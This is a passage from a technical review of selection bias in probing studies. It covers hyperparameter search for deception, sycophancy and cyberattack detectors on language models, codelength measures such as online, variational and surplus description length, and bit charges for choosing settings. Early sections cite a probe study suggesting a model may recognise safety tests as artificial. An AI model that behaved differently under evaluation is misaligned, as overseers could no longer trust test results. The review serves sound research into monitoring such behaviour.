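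The bias is probably modest. If the 400 SAD prompts divide evenly between the two classes, an AUROC of 0.816 has a standard error of about 0.02. The best of 80 equally good layers would then score about 0.05 too high if their errors were independent, and less in practice. A classifier based on special characters reached only 0.598, so selection bias can't explain the probe's whole lead over it. The researchers also tested random probes, which scored 0.517, but only at the chosen layer, without repeating the search.

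They trained the probe with the highest AUROC on SAD itself, and its score of 0.829 may include training examples. They describe its 280 training examples as 70% of the SAD subset, which implies a total of 400, but they also list 400 SAD examples for validation. To guard against this problem in comparisons across datasets, they calculated results both with and without SAD.

They then chose one of the six probes for the rest of the study, based on how well it did on several other datasets. One of these was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, which they later used as the control when they applied the probe to tests of deception. They had therefore chosen the probe partly for doing well on the control data, though they did not use the deception tests to choose it.

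Ying and colleagues tuned their probes in stages. They first compared every fifth layer of Llama 3.3 70B, keeping the probe type, the way of combining tokens and the penalty fixed. For the five best layers, they then compared three probe types, three ways of combining tokens, and whether to scale the features. Finally, they tried six penalty strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴. If scaling was either on or off, this comes to about 110 settings out of 1,728 possible combinations. If the paper had described only the last stage, readers would have known about just six of these settings.

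Each stage of tuning maximised the average AUROC of probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, and tested on another. Strong transfer between these types is also one of the paper's main results. Chance errors probably inflated the scores only slightly. Most types have about 1,200 statements, so an AUROC of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.003, and even the best score among 110 equally good settings would be less than 0.01 too high.

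The contrast with another main result is less secure. Probes trained on the five types almost completely failed (AUROC about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers don't list sycophantic lying among their tuning data, so this is a clean test of the chosen setting. But they had tuned that setting for transfer between the five types, and a search for transfer to sycophantic lying might have found a better one. The gap between the two results is probably too large for tuning to explain all of it.

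Kramár and colleagues kept their validation and test prompts separate, but they disclose that their automated search, AlphaEvolve, scored designs using some long-prompt data that the rest of the study reserved for evaluation. The main text and the appendix disagree about whether the search also used long harmless prompts. The researchers argue that contamination was probably minor, because the AlphaEvolve design also did well on a different language model and different data. But on those datasets it only tied with the ordinary attention probe, which missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 5% for the AlphaEvolve design, so success there is weak evidence about long prompts. The probe they selected for further experiments was not an AlphaEvolve design, so its scores are not affected.

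The researchers picked that probe after seeing the test results, but passed over a variant with a lower test error (2.50% instead of 2.64%) because its results varied more. They also changed their main measure once, raising the weight of missed attacks from 1 to 5. The selected probe had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to do the same task, under the old weights, but a higher error than both under the new ones. Because the researchers published results for both versions, readers can see that the change did not favour their own method.

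Wiryadi chose the layer, pooling rule and penalty by cross-validated score alone, and makes this selection easy to check by printing each probe's cross-validated score beside its score on 152 functions from other software projects.

| Language model | Cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 |
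| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.787 |

Two scores rose and three fell, and the average dropped from 0.840 to 0.814. The two highest cross-validated scores fell the most, as expected under selection bias. But each held-out score has a standard error of about 0.03, and the new projects may simply be harder, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from selection bias. All five winning probes used the strongest of the three penalties tested, which suggests that the search could have included stronger ones. The study's main result comes from a third dataset of 147 real vulnerabilities, where the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases.

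### Baselines without a history

A paper may describe its own hyperparameter search in full but give almost no detail about the tuning of the baseline it beats. The reader then needs to know which hyperparameter values were tried for the baseline and what data was used to choose among them. If the baseline score was copied from another paper, the reader also needs a correct citation to that paper.

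Kramár and colleagues found a badly tuned baseline in their own work. When they tested their designs on public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. An earlier paper had reached 0.944 on the same language model with logistic regression, which is also linear. They attributed the gap to training settings that suited much larger probes, and used the earlier result as the baseline. This cut the apparent lead of their best design from 16 points to 3. Their main cyberattack comparison has no outside result to check against, so unsuitable settings may account for part of the linear probe's poor result there too.

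McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models they had prompted or trained to do the same job. They tried four prompts for each model and kept the one that did best on development data. They made some of these choices with an earlier version of the datasets and acknowledge that not all were optimal. Training settings could matter even more. For Gemma 3 12B, updating the weights after 4 batches of examples instead of 128 raised the AUROC on one development dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9. They warn that a longer search could change the ranking of the methods.

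Several of the baseline scores in Meyoyan and Del Corro's tables come from other papers. Meyoyan and Del Corro describe their comparisons across datasets as indicative, because the methods differ in design and training data. One table also credits the ToxicChat score of MULI, a detector from 2024, to a paper published in 2023, which would mislead a reader trying to trace the tuning.

Wiryadi gave the baseline an advantage by using, for each language model, the prompt and way of reading the answer that had scored best on the test vulnerabilities. The baseline's score may therefore be too high, which would make the lead of Wiryadi's own method, the probe, look smaller than it is.

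### A working detector or a measured representation

Someone building a detector wants it to work on new inputs, and the search is part of building it. A probe for cyberattacks catches the same attacks whether it was the first design tried or the 2,500th. A score on suitable, separate test data measures how well it works on new inputs. A record of the search is still useful for estimating how much work another detector would take, or for deciding whether a new design beat an old one because it was better tuned.

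A probe's score depends on the probe's design as well as on the representation it reads. All of Kramár and colleagues' probes read activations from the same middle layer of Gemini, so the gap in test loss between the linear probe and the best design came entirely from the probes. The activations contain enough information for the best design to reach a loss of 0.025. But that figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of how clearly Gemini represents cyberattacks, because it also reflects the work of the people and software that designed the probe.

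Some claims about representations need only one successful probe. Trying 480 probes does little harm to Nguyen and colleagues' claim that a linear probe can distinguish tests from real use, provided the chosen probe also works on new data. Their later claims depend more on which probe they chose. With that probe and its threshold, they classified 37% of the prompts in one deception dataset as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in three others. They conclude that the model may recognise many safety tests as artificial. The other five probes generalised less consistently and might have given different percentages. Reporting the results of all six would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of probe.

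Ying and colleagues report a finding that depends on a setting. They compared base language models with chat versions that had received further training. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat version. They concluded that the further training had moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood.

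One paper describes the results for two pairs of Qwen models as similar, but its appendix explains that the difference appeared in those models only with a penalty of 1, not with the 10⁻⁴ selected by tuning. A company choosing a lie detector could use whichever penalty worked better, but when the claim is about how training changes a network, the disagreement between the two penalties is part of the evidence.

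## Description-length probes and the claim that they need no tuning

An unreported search would do less harm if a probe's settings barely affected its result. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed scoring probes by codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Their conclusions held across all the probe settings they tried, and they wrote that "no manual search for settings is required". Their results support that claim for a probe's depth and width. Codelength also depends on the size of the dataset and on choices they did not vary, such as the learning rate.

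### The online code

Voita and Titov call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. If Bob also had the trained probe, the codelength would be its cross-entropy in bits, summed over the labels. But Bob can't train the same probe without the labels, and sending its weights directly takes many bits. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) give the example of a network with a million weights, which takes 32 million bits to send at 32 bits per weight. That is about 200 times as many bits as Alice would need to send the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without a network.

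The online code gives Bob the probe without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training algorithm, a random seed and a division of the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ M bits each, where M is the number of possible labels.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the first block. They have the same data, algorithm and seed, so they get identical weights.
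4. Alice uses this probe to send the second block. Both then train a new probe on the first two blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label.

Let tᵢ be the number of labels that Bob has after block i, S the number of blocks, and θᵢ the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The codelength is:

L_online = t₁ log₂ M − Σ log₂ p(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations, θᵢ), summed over i = 1 to S−1

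Suppose there are 100 labels with two possible values, and the probe improves as it gets more training data:

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | None | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 41–100 | 40 | 0.4 | 24 |

The total is 54 bits, compared with 100 without a probe. The probe predicts each label before training on it, so memorising labels only helps if it makes later labels easier to predict, which it doesn't for coin flips. Blier and Ollivier prove that almost all sequences of random labels are incompressible by any method. If the code includes a description of the method, the chance of saving more than 11 bits on 100 coin flips is below one in a thousand.

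### The variational code

The variational code does send the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. The codelength is:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)], with the weights θ drawn from β

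The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, measured by the KL divergence between the two distributions. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. Training minimises the sum, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

For example, let the prior for a weight be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to encode. Reducing β's standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight whose distribution matches the prior takes no bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours switching off whole units, so training also prunes the probe.

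### Probe size and training data in one measure

To limit memorising, Hewitt and Liang had earlier narrowed the probe's hidden layers, while Zhang and Bowman had reduced its training data. Voita and Titov point out that codelength accounts for both. If a simple rule connects the representations to the labels, few weights need to be precise, which shortens the variational code. A probe can also learn such a rule from few examples, so the early blocks take fewer bits to encode and the online code is shorter.

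They also split the online codelength into a cost for the data and a cost for the model:

model cost = L_online − codelength of all the labels under a probe trained on all of them

If the final probe in the 100-label example needed 0.35 bits per label, the data would account for 35 bits and the model for the remaining 19. This split is an interpretation, since every bit Alice sends describes a label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give it a firmer basis in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by proving that the expected difference between the total and the data's share is at least as large as a description length for the trained weights, provided that the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Many probes, especially linear ones, don't fit their training labels that closely.

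The difference also counts memorised labels, which don't help on new data. A large probe might memorise 100 coin flips after Alice has sent them at one bit each. The final probe would then need almost no bits for them, so the "model" would account for nearly 100 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the bits the final model would need for the same number of new labels. New coin flips still take at least one bit each, so the excess is not positive. They developed this measure to study what language models learn from fine-tuning, but the same calculation works for a probe.

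### The experiment on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested codelength on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task. They used the same language model, ELMo, and the same kind of control task, which gives each word a random tag. The training set had 950,028 words and 45 tags. Sending the tags without a probe would take more than 5,000 kbits (a kbit is 1,000 bits). The table shows the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

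| Layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Online code, kbits: real / random | Variational code, kbits: real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is possible because a word's random tag depends only on the word, while its real tag can also depend on the sentence. But the probe needed much more data to learn the random tags, so their online code was about 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags. Voita and Titov say the random tags' codes are at least twice as long, which is true only for layers 1 and 2.

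They repeated the experiment with each of the ten architectures mentioned earlier, which had one or two hidden layers and widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, and only the narrowest probes did better on the real tags. Codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. The table gives the range of online codelengths across the ten settings.

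| Layer | Real tags, kbits | Random tags, kbits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

For the real tags, even the worst of the ten settings for layer 1 gives a code 11 kbits shorter than the best setting for layer 2. Unequal tuning of depth and width therefore couldn't have reversed this comparison.

Accuracy was also higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 in all ten settings, at 97.5% to 97.8% against 97.0% to 97.3%. Changing the random seed could reverse that order. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with seed 1, but trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with seed 0. The two layers' codelengths remained clearly different across five seeds.

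Variational training also pruned the probes, which had started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Layer | Units left, real tags | Units left, random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

At layer 1, this leaves about 40,000 of the original two million connections for the real tags and about 307,000 for the random ones. Training thus found a small probe for the real task without anyone choosing a width by hand. In a blog post about the paper, Voita (2020) argues that hand-tuning has a further problem, since a probe tuned to fail on one control task may not be reasonable for others.

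The size of the pruned probe distinguished a trained network from an untrained one less clearly than codelength did. Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo with random matrices above the word vectors, using a larger dataset with 48 part-of-speech tags. For layer 1, the pruned probe had hidden layers of 42 and 172 units on the trained network, and 50 and 228 on the random one. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, with accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%.

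### What the ten settings left out

The ten settings differed only in depth and width. Every probe had at least one hidden layer, so none was linear, and all were trained without dropout, using the Adam algorithm with a starting learning rate of 0.001. The experiment therefore does not test whether codelength stays stable when the learning rate or regularisation changes. In Johny and Sankoorikal's study of brain recordings, a badly chosen training recipe produced large false differences between networks. Such a recipe would also lengthen an online code, because a probe that has learned too little predicts the next block poorly.

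Blier and Ollivier, who applied the codes to whole image-classification networks instead of probes, found that training choices could change codelength considerably. Their best online code for CIFAR-10 took 45.3 kbits. Allowing a different number of training passes for each block, up to ten, reduced this to 34.9 kbits. Training the same architecture with and without batch normalisation and data augmentation also changed the codelength. These networks were much larger than most probes, so the effects on a probe could be smaller.

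Even among Voita and Titov's ten settings, the results for the control task were not stable, because narrow probes were worse at memorising the random tags. The codelength was always shorter for the real task than for the control task, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the probe's width. At layer 0, this difference, which a researcher might report as a kind of selectivity, ranged from 109 to 274 kbits.

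The stopping rule raises another difficulty, because it may use labels that the codelength does not count. Voita and Titov describe the online code as using a standard probe with its usual training procedure, which uses the loss on separate development data to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop. If they used this rule for the online code, Bob would also need the 40,117 development labels. Sending them without a probe would take about 220 kbits, more than twice the codelength reported for layer 1. These extra bits would be the same for every layer, so they wouldn't change the layers' order.

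In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) take almost the opposite view of tuning. For each representation, they search for the combination of architecture and weight decay with the highest "evidence", the probability that a probe assigns to all the labels after averaging over its prior on the weights. The negative logarithm of the evidence is also a codelength, and the variational code gives an upper limit on it.

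Immer and colleagues found that the best probe varied considerably with the task and the representation across 28 tasks, and they warn that relying on one configuration "might be misleading". Their search included linear probes and different strengths of weight decay, neither of which was among Voita and Titov's ten settings. In Immer and colleagues' experiments, random representations never had higher evidence than trained ones. This supports penalising complexity, but the result came from a search over probes, so it doesn't show that the search is unnecessary.

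### The prior and the choice of code

The variational code requires a prior, and the number of bits needed to encode a weight can depend greatly on which prior is used. In the earlier example, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 took 3.3 bits under a prior with standard deviation 1. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.05, the same weight would take about 290 bits. Training would shrink the weights in response, but this could make the predictions worse. *Pareto Probing* (2020) uses additional measures of a probe's complexity partly to avoid specifying a prior in advance.

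Blier and Ollivier searched over a hyperparameter, their prior's standard deviation, and chose 0.05 because it gave the shortest codes. They report similar results with other priors, so this choice may not have mattered much in their experiments.

The type of distribution allowed for β also affects the code length. A variational code is longer than the ideal Bayesian code by an amount that depends on how badly β approximates the exact distribution of the weights given the data, so a poor approximation can make a representation look worse than it is. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 22.2 kbits in one of their tables and 24.1 in another, compared with 4.1 for the online code. On CIFAR-10, their best variational code took 89.0 kbits, almost twice as many as the online code.

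Voita and Titov's variational codes were slightly shorter than their online codes on the original part-of-speech task. They suggest that the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used caused the latter's poor results. Voita and Titov also present the agreement between their two codes as a sign of reliability, and the codes ranked the representations the same way in most cases.

The two codes gave different rankings on some of the seven further tasks. For recognising named entities, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kbits against 30), but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The rankings of these layers also differed on a task that involves classifying the relation between two phrases. On coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was shorter for the random network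 than for the trained one (54.3 kbits against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

Dataset size may have contributed to the disagreement. The relation task had only 6,851 training labels, and for layer 0 its online code was 38% longer than its variational code. On the largest task, which had over two million labels, the online code was about 4% shorter. A researcher with a small dataset could calculate both codes and choose whichever supported a preferred conclusion.

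### Blocks and data order

The length of an online code also depends on how often Alice and Bob retrain the probe, even if the representation and the probe's architecture stay the same. In the 100-label example, if they don't retrain after 20 labels, the probe trained on ten labels predicts the next 30, and the code grows from 54 bits to 58. If they instead add a retraining after 70 labels, and the last 30 labels then take only 0.35 bits each, the code shrinks to 52.5 bits.

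Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the number of labels sent so far. The last block therefore contains half the labels, and a probe trained on the other half predicts them. Using the same schedule for every representation makes the comparison more even but doesn't remove the effect of the schedule, because infrequent retraining adds most to the codelength of a representation whose probe is still improving quickly.

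The order of the examples affects the codelength because it determines which ones the early probes train on. Donoway and colleagues note that shuffling the data makes the result vary but doesn't change its expected value. They recommend using the same order in every experiment or averaging over several orders. Trying several orders and keeping the shortest code would introduce selection bias, just as keeping the best of several seeds does.

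The problem is worst for small datasets. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used Voita and Titov's block schedule to test whether language models represent the age and gender of a text's author. One of its datasets had 5,269 reviews, so 0.1% of it is about five reviews. Most of the labels come much later, which limits the effect of a bad first probe. The study used the same probe settings throughout and repeated each experiment with five random initialisations. The patterns in codelength generally matched those in F1, a score based on the probe's correct and incorrect predictions.

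*On the data requirements of probing* derives a theoretical bound on the sampling error of online codelength. The bound is wider than the one for ordinary probe loss by a factor proportional to n/t₁, where n is the size of the dataset and t₁ is the size of the first block. If the first block is 0.1% of the data, that ratio is 1,000. This is a worst-case bound, though, and the actual variation can be far smaller, as it was across Voita and Titov's five seeds.

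### Rankings that change with dataset size

A larger dataset can reverse a ranking of representations by codelength, even if nothing else changes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this by plotting a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. A standard probe's loss is one point on this curve. The online codelength is approximately the area under it, from zero examples to the size of the dataset. If two representations' curves cross, which one has the smaller area can change as the dataset grows.

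In a numerical version of their theoretical example, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label depends on whether an odd number of the bits at certain fixed positions are 1. One representation is the string itself. The other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode. With the string, each label takes about one bit until the probe has seen roughly 100 examples. Those examples are enough to determine which positions matter, so the probe can then predict every later label. The total code length with the string therefore levels off at about 100 bits, while the total with the noisy copy keeps growing and exceeds 100 bits after about 213 labels.

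*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives a general explanation. A complete code has a part that describes the model, whose length is fixed, and a part that encodes the labels, which grows with the dataset. A simple rule with mediocre predictions gives the shortest code when there are few labels, but a more complex and accurate rule does when there are many. In the paper's experiments with altered images of digits, neural networks relied on different features as the amount of data changed, in the order this calculation predicts. A codelength from a small dataset may therefore reflect a shortcut rather than the property the researcher wanted to measure.

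Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal on Voita and Titov's own part-of-speech task, with the same probe architecture and hyperparameters. ELMo's context-free layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels, but with 474,838 labels it had the longest and layer 1 had the shortest.

To avoid this dependence, they propose measuring surplus description length. The researcher chooses a target loss ε and counts only the loss above it:

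surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

L(i) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i examples. In the 100-label example, a target of 0.4 bits per label gives a surplus of 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2 = 14 bits. The last 60 labels add nothing because the probe has reached the target. If the dataset had 900 more labels at 0.4 bits each, the ordinary codelength would rise from 54 to 414 bits, but the surplus would still be 14. With a target of 0.3 bits, the first 100 labels give a surplus of 24 bits, which is a lower bound because the probe has not reached the target yet.

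The table shows Whitney and colleagues' ELMo results in nats, units based on the natural logarithm and equal to about 1.44 bits each. The target loss was 0.1.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus | over 479 | over 529 | over 562 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

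With 461 labels, layer 0 ranks first by codelength, but the surplus shows that no layer has enough data to reach the target. With the larger dataset, layer 1's surplus is well under half of layer 2's, and layer 0 still hasn't reached the target.

The target can also change the ranking. In the example with 100-bit strings, when the target is 0.5 bits, the noisy copy has no surplus and the string has a surplus of about 50 bits. When the target is 0.4 bits, the string's surplus is about 60 bits, but the noisy copy's is infinite because its loss never falls that low. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. They also acknowledge that all of these measures depend on the probe's architecture and other hyperparameters, and suggest that future work could combine several probes.

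### Use in recent studies

Researchers continue to use codelength partly because of its reputation for stability. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code on the grounds that traditional probes' results depend heavily on hyperparameters. Barez and colleagues recommend preferring simple probes, comparing results with those from random representations, and considering description length when a more complex probe is more accurate.

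*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports a compression score, which is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the codelength. The score is meant to make datasets of different sizes comparable, but it still depends on dataset size. In the 100-label example, it is 100/54, or 1.9. Adding the 900 extra labels raises it to 1,000/414, or 2.4, although the representation is the same and the probe has not improved.

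*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model of time series. The researchers update the probe with each new batch mixed with some older examples, rather than retraining it on all the earlier data. This saves memory but makes the codelength depend on how they mix in the older examples. They expect a good probe to shorten the code for the real task but not for the control task. That standard suits control labels drawn separately for each example. In Voita and Titov's control task, each word kept the same random tag wherever it appeared, so probes could compress those tags too, from over 5,000 kbits to 302 kbits at layer 0.

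In all these versions of the online code, Alice and Bob must agree on the training procedure before she sends any labels. According to Yang and colleagues, both need to have the architecture, the initial weights, and the optimiser with its hyperparameters. If Alice tries several settings on the labels and uses the one with the shortest code, Bob doesn't know which one she chose. Blier and Ollivier selected the models and hyperparameters that gave the shortest codes. They note that Alice could send the hyperparameters first and that a few numbers add few bits, but a complete codelength has to include those bits.

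## Charging bits for the choice of settings

Bob needs to know which setting Alice chose because the same codeword can mean different things under different probes. In the earlier code for pairs of prompts, 0 stood for safe–safe, but a probe that gave the highest probability to unsafe–unsafe would use 0 for that pair instead. Identifying one of these two probes takes one bit, and identifying one of a larger number of settings takes more.

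### The cost of naming a setting

Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob give each setting k on the menu a weight w(k), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Just as a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, setting k then takes −log₂ w(k) bits to name, apart from rounding. If L_k is the codelength of the labels under setting k, the shortest complete message takes:

L = min over k of [L_k − log₂ w(k)]

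The second term is the selection charge. With equal weights, w(k) is 1/K and the charge is log₂ K bits for every setting. The earlier menu of 384 settings adds 8.6 bits, and the menu of 38,400 adds 15.2. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation*, a work on learning word meanings from text, includes such a term. Its total description length is the sum of the description length of the data, the description length of the fitted parameters, and log |M|, where |M| is the number of candidate models.

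Alice and Bob may prefer unequal weights if they expect some settings to work better than others. Suppose they give half the total weight to a default setting and divide the other half equally among the remaining 383. Naming the default then takes one bit, and naming any other setting takes 9.6 bits. Another setting is worth choosing over the default only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than 8.6 bits.

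Unequal weights also allow an infinite menu. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a simple code that sends any whole number k in 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. If Alice used it for the number of hidden layers, one layer would take 1 bit, two layers 3 bits, four layers 5 bits and eight layers 7 bits. The weights are 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128. The weights for all whole numbers add up to about 0.82, which is less than 1, so the code is valid without a maximum depth.

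A learning rate can take any value in a range, and naming an arbitrary real number exactly would take infinitely many bits, so Alice and Bob have to agree on a finite list. With four values for every factor of ten between 0.00001 and 0.1, there are 17 learning rates, and naming one takes 4.1 bits. With 100 values for every factor of ten, there are 401, and naming one takes 8.6 bits. The finer list is worth using only if it saves more than 4.5 bits on the labels.

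For parameters fitted to n examples, the tutorial recommends a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. That is 3.8 bits for 200 examples and 8.8 bits for 200,000. The rule comes from statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, so it is only a rough guide for a learning rate. Still, it shows that sending four hyperparameters as ordinary 32-bit numbers would be wasteful with only 200 labels to explain, because the 128 bits would cancel most savings a probe could achieve.

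The choice of random seed should be counted in the same way. If Alice picks the best of 100 seeds, she needs 6.6 bits to tell Bob which one, but she needs none if they agreed on the seed beforehand. She also sends no extra bits if she chooses the setting on a separate validation set whose labels Bob already has, because he can repeat the search and get the same setting.

### Why the charge offsets a lucky choice

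The charge makes the message decodable and also offsets the advantage that a search gains from luck. This offset is easiest to prove for labels with nothing to learn.

Suppose that n labels come from fair coin flips. All 2^n label sequences are then equally likely, and sending one without a probe takes n bits. Under a fixed setting, any sequence with a code at least d bits shorter than that uses up a share of at least 2^−(n−d) of all possible strings. Since the shares add up to at most 1, no more than 2^(n−d) sequences can have such short codes. That is a fraction 2^−d of all the sequences, so:

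P(L_k ≤ n − d) ≤ 2^−d

For one setting, the chance of saving 10 bits on coin flips is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. If Alice tries K settings, the chance that at least one of them saves d bits is at most K × 2^−d, the sum of the limits for each setting. With 4,096 settings and d = 10, this limit is 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Now add log₂ K bits to every code. To save d bits in total, a setting has to save d + log₂ K bits on the labels themselves. The chance that any setting does so is at most:

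K × 2^−(d + log₂ K) = 2^−d

With unequal weights, setting k has a chance of at most w(k) × 2^−d. These chances also add up to at most 2^−d, which is the limit for a single setting that Alice fixed in advance.

In the most extreme search, Alice's menu contains a separate code for every possible label sequence, so one of the codes sends the actual labels in almost no bits. The tutorial warns that someone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that sends it as "1". But the menu has 2^n codes, so naming one takes n bits, which cancels the saving.

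The calculation is the Bonferroni correction in different units. A saving of d bits on coin-flip labels has a p-value of at most 2^−d, so the usual threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by K, which raises the required saving by log₂ K bits. For the earlier search over 49 layers, this adds 5.6 bits, raising the requirement from 4.3 bits to 9.9. Unequal weights correspond to dividing the 0.05 unequally among the tests.

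Like the Bonferroni correction, the charge can be too strict. The proof holds however the settings are related, but if two settings always give the same predictions, listing both raises the charge without giving Alice another chance to get lucky. The charge for a grid of 40 closely spaced penalties is 5.3 bits, even if it behaves like a grid of five, for which 2.3 bits would be enough.

Accuracy scores follow the same mathematics. If b = log₂ K is the selection charge, the earlier formula for selection bias, σ√(2 ln K), becomes:

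σ√(2 ln 2 × b)

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, prove a bound of this form for image classifiers, where b is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, plus some bits for the desired confidence. For a 75% accurate probe, 500 examples and a 12-bit choice, the formula gives 7.9 points before the confidence bits are added. Four times as many examples would halve this figure, while halving the number of bits would cut it by only 29%.

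### When twelve bits change the answer

Suppose a researcher compares representations A and B on 200 two-way labels, which take 200 bits to send without a probe. For A, the researcher tries every combination of 32 layers, 4 pooling rules, 4 penalties and 8 learning rates, 4,096 settings in all, and the shortest code takes 150 bits. For B, the researcher uses one setting chosen in advance, and the code takes 158 bits. A's code is 8 bits shorter before counting the choice of setting. Naming one of 4,096 settings takes 12 bits, so A's complete code takes 162 bits, 4 more than B's.

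The reversal reflects how weak the evidence for A was. If B's probabilities were exactly right, a single setting for A fixed in advance would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of beating B by 8 bits. Across 4,096 settings, the expected number that beat B by that much could be as high as 4,096/256 = 16, so luck could easily account for A's lead.

The same search barely affects the comparison when the dataset is larger. The table assumes both probes need the same number of bits per label as before, but in practice an online code usually needs fewer as the probe gets more training data.

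| Labels | A before the charge | A with 12 bits added | B | Shorter complete code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 162 | 158 | B, by 4 bits |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,512 | 1,580 | A, by 68 bits |
| 200,000 | 150,000 | 150,012 | 158,000 | A, by 7,988 bits |

A's lead is 0.04 bits per label, so its total lead exceeds the 12-bit charge once there are more than 300 labels. In general, a lead of δ bits per label adds up to more than the charge when the number of labels exceeds log₂ K / δ. With a lead of 0.001 bits per label, the same search would need more than 12,000 labels.

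With 200,000 labels, A's lead is too large to be luck, but it can still come from unequal tuning, because charging A for its search doesn't show what the same search would have done for B. If the researcher also tuned B's probe, B might need only 149,000 bits. The selection charge would then be 12 bits for each representation, and B would need 1,000 fewer bits than A.

If the researcher uses the same menu with equal weights for both representations, the charges cancel when the code lengths are compared. Both codes are still longer, which matters if the question is whether either representation gives a shorter code than sending the labels without a probe. The charges differ when one menu is larger than the other. With equal weights, choosing among 48 layers takes two bits more than choosing among 12. With unequal weights, the charges can differ even on a shared menu, because one representation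 may do best with the default setting and the other with an unusual one.

The charge is small even in a large study such as Voita and Titov's. Naming one of their ten architectures takes 3.3 bits, while picking the best architecture instead of the worst shortens the online code by about 9,000 bits for real part-of-speech tags on ELMo's layer 1. Including all three layers in the choice gives 30 options and raises the charge to 4.9 bits. A charge of 1,000 bits would require a choice among 2^1,000 settings, far more than anyone could try.

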